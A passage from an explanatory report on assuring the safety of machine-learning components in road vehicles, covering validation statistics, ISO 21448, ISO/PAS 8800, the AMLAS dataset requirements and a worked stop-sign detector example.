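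Suppose hazardous events occur independently, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is then e^(−*rn*). A test without events is convincing only if it would be unlikely at a rate as high as *r*. For 95% confidence, the probability must be no more than 5%:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours, a developer needs about 3,000 hours without a failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7/*r*, or 4,700 hours.

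Such a target is practical for driver assistance. Werling and colleagues give one failure per 1,000 hours as an example of an acceptable rate for a lane-keeping system, because a simple limiter prevents violent steering and the driver can correct a gentle drift. A self-driving car needs a much lower rate because it has no attentive driver to correct its errors.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated what this means for fatal crashes in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance automated cars would have to drive without a fatality just to show that they are probably no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure their fatality rate to within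 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles.

Uber's mileage in Tempe fell far short of this. Its cars had travelled the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times before the crash, a total of 560,000 miles. Even if the software had driven every mile without a fatality, that would have shown only that the fatality rate was below one per 187,000 miles, a limit almost 500 times the human rate.

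Developers can reduce the distance they must drive by counting events that are more common than deaths. For example, if a vehicle is following closely in one out of 10 cases of needless braking, and its driver fails to stop in one out of 100 of those, then one needless braking in 1,000 leads to a collision. Testing a target for needless braking would then take a thousandth of the driving needed to test a target for collisions. The reduction depends on those two fractions, which the developer must also support with evidence.

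Another approach is to test components separately. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor never misses the pedestrian, the second misses once and the third misses twice. If their errors are independent, the chance that the combined system misses a pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole system would require about 100,000 successful stops, roughly 100 times as many encounters.

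But fog can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. If some shared cause blinded two of the sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the combined system would fail about ten times as often as calculated. A test of 1,000 encounters would have only about a 10% chance of including such a case. Werling and colleagues state the independence assumption and describe their work as a first analysis. They also complain that ISO 21448 "stays vague" about how to divide a vehicle-level risk target among components, though it recommends doing so at Level 3 and above.

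### Software changes and simulation

The rule of three applies to a fixed system in a fixed mix of driving conditions. If a company has driven 200 million miles and then changes the software, those miles are evidence about the old version. The company may argue that a small change to ordinary code cannot affect the rest of the system, but that argument is weaker for a retrained network, whose weights may be quite different. The rule also needs a unit of exposure, such as hours or miles, which is harder to define for a general-purpose AI model.

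On a strict view, the count restarts at zero after each change. Even this may be too lenient when the change repairs a failure found in testing. In a 1997 paper on when to stop testing safety-critical software, listed in ISO's bibliography, Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed that repeating the original test after a repair is not always cautious enough, because the failure is evidence that the software was less reliable than its developers had believed.

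Scenario tests and simulation can recover some of the lost evidence. Developers can quickly run a new version through thousands of known scenarios, vary the speed and position of each road user, and check that earlier problems have not returned. They can also create dangerous situations that a test fleet would rarely meet. Fortune reported that, after the Tempe crash, Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. If Uber was right, it had made one known scenario safe, but that is little evidence of how the new version would handle others.

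A simulation also depends on its model of the sensors. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements to see what the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have done. Uber had disabled that braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. In 17 variations the car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. But the NTSB notes that Volvo assumed the sensors worked ideally. The simulation therefore tested the timing and strength of the braking, but not whether the real sensors would have recognized a person with a bicycle in the dark.

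Simulation cannot show how often a situation occurs on real roads unless developers have measured that separately. A catalogue of scenarios also cannot include a triggering condition that nobody has thought of.

### The problem of unknown scenarios

The main objection to the four-area model is that nobody can count the scenarios in Area 3. Developers can list the problems they have found and solved, but they cannot tell what share of all the problems these represent.

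Two hypothetical systems show why the share matters. The first has ten hidden triggering conditions, each occurring once in a million hours, and the second has 10,000, each occurring once in a billion hours. Both behave hazardously about once in 100,000 hours, so a test of that length would probably give similar results for both. Repairing one problem removes a tenth of the risk in the first system but only a ten-thousandth in the second, where developers could find and fix problems for years with almost no effect on safety.

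ISO 21448 does not require a complete list. Under its clause on unknown scenarios, developers evaluate the residual risk, and a validation target can support this without identifying the remaining problems. In both invented systems, 300,000 hours without an event would be strong evidence that the total rate is below one in 100,000 hours, whatever the causes. This is a reasonable answer to the objection when the target is modest enough to test and the test driving resembles later use. For fatal crashes at Level 3 and above, the required test distances make this approach much less practical, so developers must rely on arguments about components and simulation, which involve assumptions.

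The standard also relies on field monitoring, in which developers watch for hazardous behaviour after release, assess new problems and correct them. Mohseni and colleagues assign inputs unlike the training data to the unknown hazardous area, and a runtime monitor might detect some of these before they cause harm. Monitoring also provides the mileage that testing cannot. If 100,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles a year, they cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 100 days, although the cars are already on public roads by then.

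## What does ISO/PAS 8800 ask of a developer?

ISO 21448 left most of its advice on machine learning in an annex that developers may ignore. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, contains requirements on the subject. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It concentrates on machine learning in general and does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks.

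ISO/PAS 8800 calls the AI-based part of a vehicle system the "AI system". An AI system contains one or more AI components, which may be trained models or the processing steps before and after them.

### How the three documents divide the work

Engineers still identify hazards and rate risks for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific document. They then assign some of the resulting safety requirements to the AI system, and ISO/PAS 8800, which has no hazard analysis of its own, starts from those requirements. It tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of the AI system, and extends the concepts of ISO 21448 to cover a system that works as built but performs too poorly.

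ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize its performance. ISO 21448 does not apply because an engine controller needs no awareness of its surroundings. ISO/PAS 8800 does apply because the controller's output could still be unsafe, for instance if it made the engine deliver power the driver had not requested.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, worked through a similar case at the Swedish research institute RISE. Their AI component estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the charger may continue to fill a full battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. The system has no cameras or radar, so Skoglund and colleagues used ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 without ISO 21448. The work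 on such an estimator would divide roughly like this:

| Problem or component | Where engineers deal with it |
|---|---|
| The hazard of gas in the cabin, and its ASIL | Vehicle-level analysis under ISO 26262 |
| A broken voltage sensor | ISO 26262 |
| Conventional code that prepares the sensor signals | ISO 26262, even if the code is inside the AI system |
| A memory fault that corrupts the model's weights | ISO 26262, as tailored by ISO/PAS 8800 |
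| Poor estimates for old batteries, which the training data lacked | ISO/PAS 8800 |

The estimator also has a simple monitor, a conventional program that checks voltage and temperature and can block the AI's output. Engineers can develop the monitor to a high ASIL much more easily than the model. But the monitor handles only some of the ways the estimate can go wrong, so Skoglund and colleagues assign some safety requirements to the model too. If the monitor could catch every dangerous error, the model would need none, and ISO/PAS 8800 would have little to add, because its guidance applies where engineers assign safety requirements to AI.

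### From root cause to hazard

ISO/PAS 8800 proposes a causal model to help developers trace a network's errors to their causes and effects. A root cause, such as a training set with few night scenes, leads to an AI error on certain inputs. If nothing later in the AI system corrects the error, the system's output is insufficient, and the vehicle may behave hazardously.

Burton (2022) set out a model of this kind in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* while ISO was drafting ISO/PAS 8800, and proposed that the document refer to one. According to his profile on AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, he led the development of ISO/PAS 8800 and convenes the ISO working group on AI safety in road vehicles.

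Burton adapted a standard account of computer failures, in which a fault produces an erroneous state, which can produce a failure. In his version, the trained model has an insufficiency, a triggering condition exposes it, and the model makes an error. The error becomes a safety failure only if post-processing does not catch it. For example, a plausibility check might reject a pedestrian detection that moves faster than a person can.

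Developers can therefore intervene during design, by removing causes, or during operation, by stopping errors from having an effect. Burton lists possible measures for a pedestrian detector, including these:

| Error | Cause | Design measure | Operational measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| Wrong classification | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | None |
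| False detection | Conditions have changed since training | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

Some errors have only one safeguard, and a measure that works well against one class of error may do nothing against another. A filter that removes 99% of false detections will not find a missed pedestrian. Burton therefore wants developers to show what share of each class of error their operational measures catch.

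He also gives a mathematical definition of what the AI system must achieve. In the ideal case, it fulfils a contract:

for every input *i*: if *A*(*i*) holds, then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) holds

Here *A* is a set of assumptions about the situation, such as a pedestrian within a certain distance and not too hidden. *M*(*i*) is the system's output, and *G* is the guarantee that this output must satisfy, such as placing the pedestrian accurately enough to avoid a collision. Nobody can check every input, so Burton replaces the contract with a probability:

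P(*G* holds, given that *A* holds) ≥ *AC*

*AC* is the acceptance criterion, here the lowest tolerable probability of success. The probability of success depends on how often each input occurs on the road, which developers never know exactly. They can measure the failure rate on a test set, but that measurement gives every test input the same weight.

A detector's miss rate on the road can be very different from its miss rate on a test set. Suppose a test set has 9,000 daytime pictures, in which a detector misses 1% of pedestrians, and 1,000 night pictures, in which it misses 10%. With one pedestrian per picture, it misses 190 out of 10,000, or 1.9%. If half of the car's real encounters with pedestrians happen at night, the miss rate on the road will be 5.5%.

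Burton therefore combines four categories of evidence: the measured failure rate, tests for particular weaknesses in the model, the effectiveness of operational measures, and the design choices made to reduce errors. Even together, these don't prove that the criterion is met. Developers have to infer that it is, and Burton advises making this "leap of faith" as small as possible. The assurance clause of ISO/PAS 8800 also has a subclause on categories of evidence.

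### The life cycle

Clauses 7 to 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 follow the development of an AI system, and each ends with a list of work products. ISO marks requirements with the word "shall", and *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) paraphrases many of them. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the guide for BSI, the British standards body. It applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a road-sign detector.

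Clause 7 deals with safety management. It provides a reference life cycle based on the V-model, but developers expect to repeat it several times because they learn what a model can do only after training it. Hawkins's guide does not cover this clause's requirements.

The developer's next task is to write an assurance argument, a structured case that the AI system is acceptably safe. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) puts this argument at the start of the life cycle, together with the safety requirements. Developers then extend it as they collect evidence. One requirement in the design phase is that developers must argue that the measures they choose are effective.

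Under Clause 9, developers turn the requirements they receive from the vehicle level into more detailed AI safety requirements. They also define the input space and list known insufficiencies, with the parts of the input space where each occurs. If the AI system meets its requirements in only part of the input space, developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the larger system. For example, if the battery estimator is unreliable in severe cold, the battery engineers could limit charging at low temperatures, which may be easier than improving the model.

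Clause 10 covers the choice of technology and architecture. Its work products are the architecture, the development process and the implemented component. Developers must justify that the technology they have selected can meet the AI safety requirements. This is a weaker demand than that of Salay and Czarnecki, who wanted developers to ask first whether they needed machine learning at all. A battery company could meet the ISO requirement without explaining why it had abandoned conventional methods of estimating charge.

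For data, developers produce a dataset life cycle, a specification of dataset requirements, and evidence from their checks and safety analyses. They must be able to trace the dataset requirements to the AI safety requirements.

Under Clause 12, developers verify the AI system against its own safety requirements and validate it after integration by checking that it does what the vehicle-level engineers asked of it. They produce the integrated AI system, a verification report and a validation report. Every test case for an AI component must have pass/fail criteria, but the developers derive these from their own requirements. They must also provide evidence to support confidence that the system has no unintended functions, which is difficult to show for a network that nobody can interpret.

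In the safety analysis of Clause 13, developers look for how AI errors could violate the safety requirements. They must analyse the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", its architectural elements. According to Skoglund and colleagues, after a failed test engineers estimate the effect on safety, look for the root cause in the requirements, the data or the model's design, and change whichever is responsible. They can use established techniques such as fault trees, which start with a failure and work back to the events that could produce it.

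Clause 14 covers measures during operation, including collecting field data and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. During design, developers must identify safety requirements that support these measures. The battery estimator's argument needs to be revisited because batteries age, and a model that learned from new ones may become less accurate. Skoglund and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring to check that the assumptions made in training still hold.

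The last clause, on tools, covers how far developers can rely on the frameworks and software they use to build a model. Hawkins leaves this clause out too, but he reports a related design-phase requirement that developers identify differences between the development environment and the computer that will run the model, and assess how those differences could affect safety. For example, a network trained on a large server may give slightly different answers after engineers compress it to fit a chip in the car. According to ISO's abstract, the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. A company that uses a language model to write test code will therefore find little in the document about how far to trust that tool.

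### An argument in place of a pass mark

None of these requirements states how safe the AI system has to be. ISO admits in the introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Its reasons are that AI has too many different uses in vehicles and that the technology is changing too quickly. The document instead offers principles for building an assurance argument specific to each project.

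An assurance argument links claims to evidence. For the battery estimator, the main claim might be that the model does not add an unreasonable risk of overcharging. Developers could support it with three narrower claims: that estimates stay within a stated error for batteries of all relevant ages and temperatures, that the monitor blocks the worst of the remaining errors, and that field data will reveal any decline in accuracy. Test results would support the first claim, and tests with injected sensor faults would support the second.

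A reviewer might object that all the test batteries were new. In Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, such an objection is called a "defeater", and developers must either answer it or openly accept it as a residual risk. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses Assurance 2.0 because it makes developers look for reasons their system might be unsafe.

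There is a good case for ISO's approach, because an error rate that is harmless in an engine controller could be disastrous in a pedestrian detector, and a table of techniques written in 2024 would soon be out of date. Salay and colleagues had already asked for ISO 26262 to allow more freedom in the choice of methods. Burton expected that no single set of methods would suit every application, but he hoped that proven methods would emerge over time for particular applications.

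General principles are also easier to apply in other fields. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, told a European Space Agency conference that relatively little of ISO/PAS 8800 is specific to cars. They recommended it as an interim solution for other industries, such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power.

Conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 reveals little about the level of risk. ISO 26262 sets no maximum failure rate for software either, but its tables at least list the techniques an assessor will expect from an ASIL D developer. ISO/PAS 8800 puts its detailed catalogues of measures and performance metrics in informative annexes. Two companies could therefore set different accuracy thresholds for the same function and both claim conformity if they defended their choices well enough.

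Much then depends on the quality of the argument. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual safety-case diagrams help organize an argument but give limited guidance on whether the evidence is sufficient. Companies sometimes draw the diagrams to document decisions they have already made.

Chen and colleagues' case study of a driving system from the British company Wayve illustrates the difficulty. The system uses a single end-to-end network, the design that Salay and colleagues advised against. A full argument under Chen and colleagues' scheme would have at least 150 parts. The evidence that the right people are testing the system includes their CVs, which assessors check against criteria for qualifications and experience. The evidence for the monitoring methods includes audit reports. Such documents can show that a company is competent and well organized, but not how often its cars will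 crash. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly qualitative checks are not enough for complex evidence.

ISO could hardly have set a pass mark when nobody knew how to justify one. But without a pass mark, a customer or regulator can't rely on a claim of conformity to judge whether a system is safe enough, and has to examine the developer's safety argument.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/TS 5083

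ISO/PAS 8800 is one of a group of documents published within about two years. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives guidance on AI in safety functions for any industry. It classifies an application by what the AI does (its "usage level") and by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology (its "technology class"). Existing standards are sufficient for Class I technologies, so a developer of some simple AI technologies could use ISO 26262 alone.

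ISO/PAS 8800 adapts several parts of the report to road vehicles, including its treatment of safety properties, virtual testing and redundant architectures. It does not explicitly use the classes or levels. The deciding factor is whether engineers have given the AI a safety requirement, either because it performs the function itself or because it acts as a safety mechanism for something else.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers whole automated driving systems, mainly at Levels 3 and 4. Chen and colleagues describe it as an overarching document that builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and also covers the period after a vehicle's release. For that period, they draw from it the activities of monitoring, incident handling, change management, and updates and maintenance. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives the annex's title as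 "Safety and cybersecurity for AI – application to automated driving systems", so its subject is wider than that of ISO/PAS 8800, whose title refers only to safety.

ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800 influenced each other. ISO/PAS 8800 came out while ISO/TS 5083 was still a draft, but it already harmonized that draft's Annex B with the machine-learning annex of ISO 21448. A company developing a Level 3 car would use ISO/TS 5083 for the vehicle and ISO/PAS 8800 for its AI systems.

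### Published criticisms

Werling and colleagues find that ISO/PAS 8800, like ISO 21448, does not explain how to divide a vehicle-level risk target among components. The document assumes that somebody has already converted the target into error rates or other metrics for the AI component. They say that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems.

The best reply is that vehicle-level engineers should do the conversion. The number of errors a camera network may make depends on the other sensors, the brakes and the speed of the car, none of which the network's developers control. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires these developers to report any requirement they cannot meet, so that the vehicle-level engineers can change how the requirements are divided. Hawkins gives an example of converting a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles into a detection rate per video frame. He lists the factors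 that connect the two figures but does not show the calculation.

Mistakes are likely in that calculation. A detector that finds pedestrians in 95% of frames might miss each pedestrian for a moment, which the rest of the system can tolerate. Or it might miss one pedestrian in 20 completely, which would be unacceptable even though the score is the same. The reply explains why the conversion is outside ISO/PAS 8800, but developers still need a method for it. Werling and colleagues propose one based on simulation and on statistical models of each component, and present it as building on ISO/PAS 8800.

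Systems that learn while in use raise another difficulty. Chen and colleagues say that AMLAS, a University of York method for building assurance arguments about machine learning, does not fully address them. They do not make this criticism of ISO/PAS 8800, which they say includes "continuous learning and adaptation". But the relevant heading in Clause 14 is "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". This sequence suits a manufacturer that collects data from its cars, trains a new version and approves it before release. A network that changed its own weights on the road would no longer be the one the manufacturer approved, so the sequence does not suit it. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the weights fixed between releases.

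*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800's treatment of large language models. It focuses on value alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend and consider acceptable) and finds only a few short sections on it in the document. It also builds a safety argument about a language model whose slow response delays the steering, and concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such systems.

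A defender of ISO/PAS 8800 could answer that the document was not meant to cover individual AI methods, and that it already requires developers to justify the ones they choose. A developer who wants a language model to steer a car must justify the claim that it can meet the safety requirements, including those on response time, and should choose something else if there is no convincing justification. This answer is persuasive for steering.

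ISO/PAS 8800 is less helpful to a carmaker that buys its model from another company. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* distinguishes "upstream" assurance of the model provider's work from "downstream" assurance of the product built with the model. It treats value alignment as an upstream problem that downstream measures can only mitigate. If the model runs in a data centre, its development is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. The document does cover the vehicle's interactions with such external AI, and ISO suggests using it as a reference for the external AI itself where no other guidance exists.

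## How does a dataset become evidence of safety?

Developers can specify a trained model's data even though they cannot fully specify its behaviour. Werling and colleagues observe that safety work on machine learning therefore shifts from the implementation to the data and tools. Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 formalises the work on data. Developers specify a dataset much as engineers specify a mechanical part, check it for defects that could make the model unsafe, and keep the records as evidence for the assurance argument.

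### Four properties of a dataset

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out AMLAS, the University of York method, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, almost four years before ISO/PAS 8800. The method has six stages, from defining the model's safety role to deploying the model. At each stage, developers fill in a template for one part of the safety argument.

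At the data stage, they write requirements for four properties, which Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) had proposed in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*:

| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the place and equipment in which the model will work | Only German road signs, for a car on UK roads |
| Completeness | The data cover the conditions the model will meet and their combinations | No half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning |
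| Balance | No important class or feature is too rare | A model for detecting kidney failure, with 93.6% of its data from men |
| Accuracy | Labels and measurements are correct | Labellers mark the position of half-hidden pedestrians in different ways |

For Hawkins and colleagues, the data only have to make a safe model possible, and tests must show whether training produced one. Developers use their own test data to choose between candidate models. A separate team then assembles "verification data" to find realistic situations in which the chosen model fails. The developers must not see these examples, because they could train the model to handle those particular pictures without correcting the general weakness.

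### A trial at a pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), at Bosch and York, applied the four properties to a public dataset in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They consider a hypothetical self-driving car that travels on UK roads in daylight and must stop if someone is on a pedestrian crossing. It has to detect pedestrians from 50 metres away so that it can brake comfortably from 60 km/h. They assume that comfortable braking reduces the speed by 20 km/h every second. The car would then stop in about 25 metres, which leaves about 25 metres for the system to react.

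The detector must also place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position, and must not miss anyone in more than one video frame out of five. The researchers derived 14 more requirements for the data from these. For example, labellers mark each pedestrian with a rectangle called a bounding box. If the box leaves out an outstretched arm, a model could match the box closely and still misplace the pedestrian by more than 50 centimetres. If the boxes are too big, the model will treat empty road as occupied. The researchers therefore required each box to contain the whole person and to be at most 10% wider or taller than the smallest box that could.

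When checked against the requirements, JAAD, a set of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, clearly met only the two about the camera. It had no British crossings, no fog and no running pedestrians, and in most pictures the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. Its documentation did not explain how the labels were checked.

Gauerhof and colleagues also trained a detector on JAAD and measured its "log-average miss rate", the share of pedestrians it missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. The rate was 8% for unobstructed pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels tall. It rose to 62% when something hid more than three-quarters of the person. Distant people look small, so the detector performed worst at the distances where detection matters most. The lack of distant pedestrians in the data may have contributed, although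 people who appear small are hard for any detector to find.

A checklist of conditions can be misleading, because a developer could tick "snow" without having any evidence about driving through a snowstorm. The detector missed a smaller share of small, unobstructed pedestrians in snow (39%) than in the dataset as a whole, but the videos showed snow only on the ground, not falling.

### Dataset safety analysis in Clause 11

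ISO divides the dataset life cycle into safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks the dataset against its own requirements, and validation checks whether it suits its purpose. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, the clause applies to systems that learn from labelled data, unlabelled data or a mixture, a list that does not include reinforcement learning.

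Safety analysis takes up about six of the clause's 15 pages. Developers must identify possible defects in the dataset and their root causes, and determine whether the defects could lead the AI system to violate a safety requirement. They then write dataset requirements that prevent the defects or reduce their effects.

In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2025) describe several techniques for this analysis. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a design. Applying "no" to night-time pictures of pedestrians, they might find that the dataset has none because the test cars drove only during office hours. A model trained on that dataset could miss people in the dark. The developers could collect data at night or ask the vehicle-level engineers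 to restrict the function to daylight.

ISO/PAS 8800 lists more dataset properties than AMLAS. Abbaspour and colleagues give nine: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means that information must not leak from one dataset into another. Successive video frames are almost identical, so if one frame is in the training data and the next is in the test data, the test partly measures what the model has memorized. Testing on the streets used for training causes a similar problem.

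Such leakage has affected nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two well-known driving datasets that developers use to train networks to map the road from a car's sensors. In each dataset, the same places appear in both the training and test data. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research in which separating the sets geographically significantly lowered the networks' measured performance and cast doubt on some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best.

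A dataset can pass formal checks without being much use. One sample requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues is for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. This would rule out a set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated but allow 10,000 badly annotated pictures of one street. Reviewers are supposed to check that 10,000 is statistically adequate, but the worked example contains no calculation. Another requirement accepts labelled pedestrians only if no more than 70% of the person is hidden, so developers who follow it will have no training examples of people who are more hidden than that.

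### The stop-sign detector

Hawkins's BSI guide follows an illustrative road-sign detector through one round of development. The vehicle-level engineers start with a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and give the detector three requirements:

1. It must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
2. Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one with a probability above 99% per frame.
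3. It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A rate per frame is hard to convert into a rate per sign. The camera in the pedestrian study took 30 frames per second, so at 50 km/h it would photograph a sign about 170 times over the last 80 metres. If the detector missed 5% of frames at random, the chance of missing ten particular frames in a row would be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

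But a branch that hides a sign in one frame will usually hide it in the next, so the detector could miss one sign in 20 completely, as in the earlier pedestrian example. A car that passed 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles would then miss five. False detections can also persist across frames. The car can ignore an advertisement that looks like a stop sign for one frame, but may brake if the resemblance lasts two seconds.

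Developers can avoid this problem by counting signs. Hawkins says the system architect can specify how many frames the car needs to recognize each sign. A test could count a sign as detected only if the network finds it in that many frames before the car has to brake. The pedestrian study's one-in-five rule similarly applies to each person. Gauerhof and colleagues lacked the software to test that rule, although JAAD's labels follow individual people from frame to frame.

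Counting signs rather than frames also greatly reduces the apparent amount of evidence, because each sign counts only once under the rule of three, however many frames show it.

### One score for three requirements

Hawkins combines the three requirements into one figure, a "mean average precision" (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. It is built from simpler measures:

- Intersection over union (IoU) compares the detector's box with the correct one. It is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. A detection counts as correct if its IoU is above a chosen threshold, often 0.5.
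- Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct.
- Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds.

The detector gives each possible sign a confidence score, and the car ignores any sign that scores below a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off increases recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision is the area under a graph of precision against recall as the cut-off changes. Mean average precision is usually the mean of this area over all object classes, and sometimes also over several IoU thresholds.

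Hawkins sets the target for stop signs alone. This matters because the mean over all 43 classes could be 0.90 even if stop signs scored 0.06, as long as the other 42 classes scored 0.92.

Even for a single class, the score can hide important differences. Consider two invented detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Signs it can find at any cut-off | 90% | 100% |
| Precision up to that point | 100% | 90% |
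| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Detector A never gives a false alarm, but it misses 10% of the signs and so fails the 95% requirement. Detector B finds every sign, but one in ten of its reports is false. Both just reach the target of 0.90, so a detector can reach the target and still fail the first safety requirement.

The position requirement poses a similar problem, because IoU measures overlap in the image and the requirement is in metres. Suppose a sign 75 centimetres wide is 80 metres away and appears about 9.4 pixels wide. If the detector's box is one pixel too narrow and one pixel too short, the IoU is still about 0.8. But a car that judged distance only from the box's size would place the sign almost 10 metres too far away. A second sensor or a map could correct the error, but the mAP score would not reveal it.

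Hawkins recognizes that developers must justify the 0.90 threshold against all three requirements, including by calculating distances from the video. They must also choose between candidate models by considering how a missed sign and a false sign would each affect the car. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues go further and warn that relying too heavily on one measure can produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. The simplest remedy is to report missed signs, false signs and position errors separately, at the cut-off the car will use.

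### German pictures for British roads

The developers in Hawkins's example have about 52,000 pictures from German roads, showing 43 classes of sign. They write five data requirements and deal with them as follows:

| Requirement | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Pictures represent what the car's camera will see | Confirm that the original camera performed comparably and had the same resolution |
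| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Remove signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Train the labellers and check random samples |
| Each sign has the same number of pictures | Merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and use fewer speed-limit signs |
| Pictures cover every viable combination of conditions | Create synthetic pictures to make up for a lack of heavy rain |

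Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson gave the use of German signs for British roads as their example of irrelevant data. Removing the unsuitable German signs would still leave the dataset without the British signs that have no German equivalent. Stop signs are less of a problem because they look much the same in both countries. But Germans drive on the right, so most signs in the German images will be on the opposite side from where a British car will see them, which checking the camera's resolution would not reveal.

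These requirements omit the data from the network's earlier training. To save time, the developers retrain a network previously used in an autonomous truck. Hawkins argues that the two driving situations are similar enough that this does not compromise safety. But the truck's training data still influenced the network, so a full argument would need to show where those data came from and what they lacked.

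People draw most of the label boxes by hand, and Hawkins notes that mistakes become more likely as the labelling team grows. Label errors can also make a detector appear better than it is. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 signs, but labellers overlook 30 that are partly hidden, and the detector misses the same 30. If it finds 930 of the 970 labelled signs, its recall appears to be 96% when it is really 93%, which is below the requirement.

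A random check of existing boxes would miss those 30 signs because they have no boxes, so reviewers have to search whole pictures. AMLAS suggests having several people agree on each label, but the way they reach agreement matters too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled on labels by adjudication than when they used a majority vote.

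Many companies now use other AI models to label driving data. Abbaspour and colleagues report that these models make unpredictable errors, which slows human review. They also cite a semi-automatic tool that reduced manual work by 33–36% and was almost as accurate as manual labelling. That comparison uses the manual labels as the correct answers, so it cannot reveal mistakes that people and the tool share. The same problem arises if the labelling model and the detector have similar weaknesses.

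Hawkins's developers add fog to pictures with simple formulas and use generative AI to add rain and glare. They check random samples of the AI-generated pictures for relevance and accuracy. The verification team also alters existing pictures when it cannot get real ones of a difficult situation.

If both teams used the same generator, the network could learn to handle the generator's version of rain and pass verification without having to handle real rain. AMLAS requires developers to identify differences between a simulation and the real world and show that the differences do not matter for safety. ISO/PAS 8800 offers little help in judging the generator itself because it lacks guidelines for AI-based tools.

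Abbaspour and colleagues are more optimistic about synthetic tests. They propose generating hazardous shadows in a simulator and adding them to the test data, and say this provides objective evidence that the system meets its requirements in extreme conditions. To support that conclusion, somebody must also show that the detector makes similar errors with simulated and real shadows. Developers with only a few real pictures of a rare condition could reserve them for this comparison instead of using them for training.

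### Counting the conditions

The detector must reach its mAP target over six conditions. Rain, fog and glare each have four levels in Hawkins's table, while ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign each have three. The number of combinations is:

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

For 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304 combinations, but the developers began with only about 52,000 pictures. The actual requirement is smaller because it covers only "viable" combinations, and merging or removing classes reduces it further. Hawkins does not say how many combinations remain.

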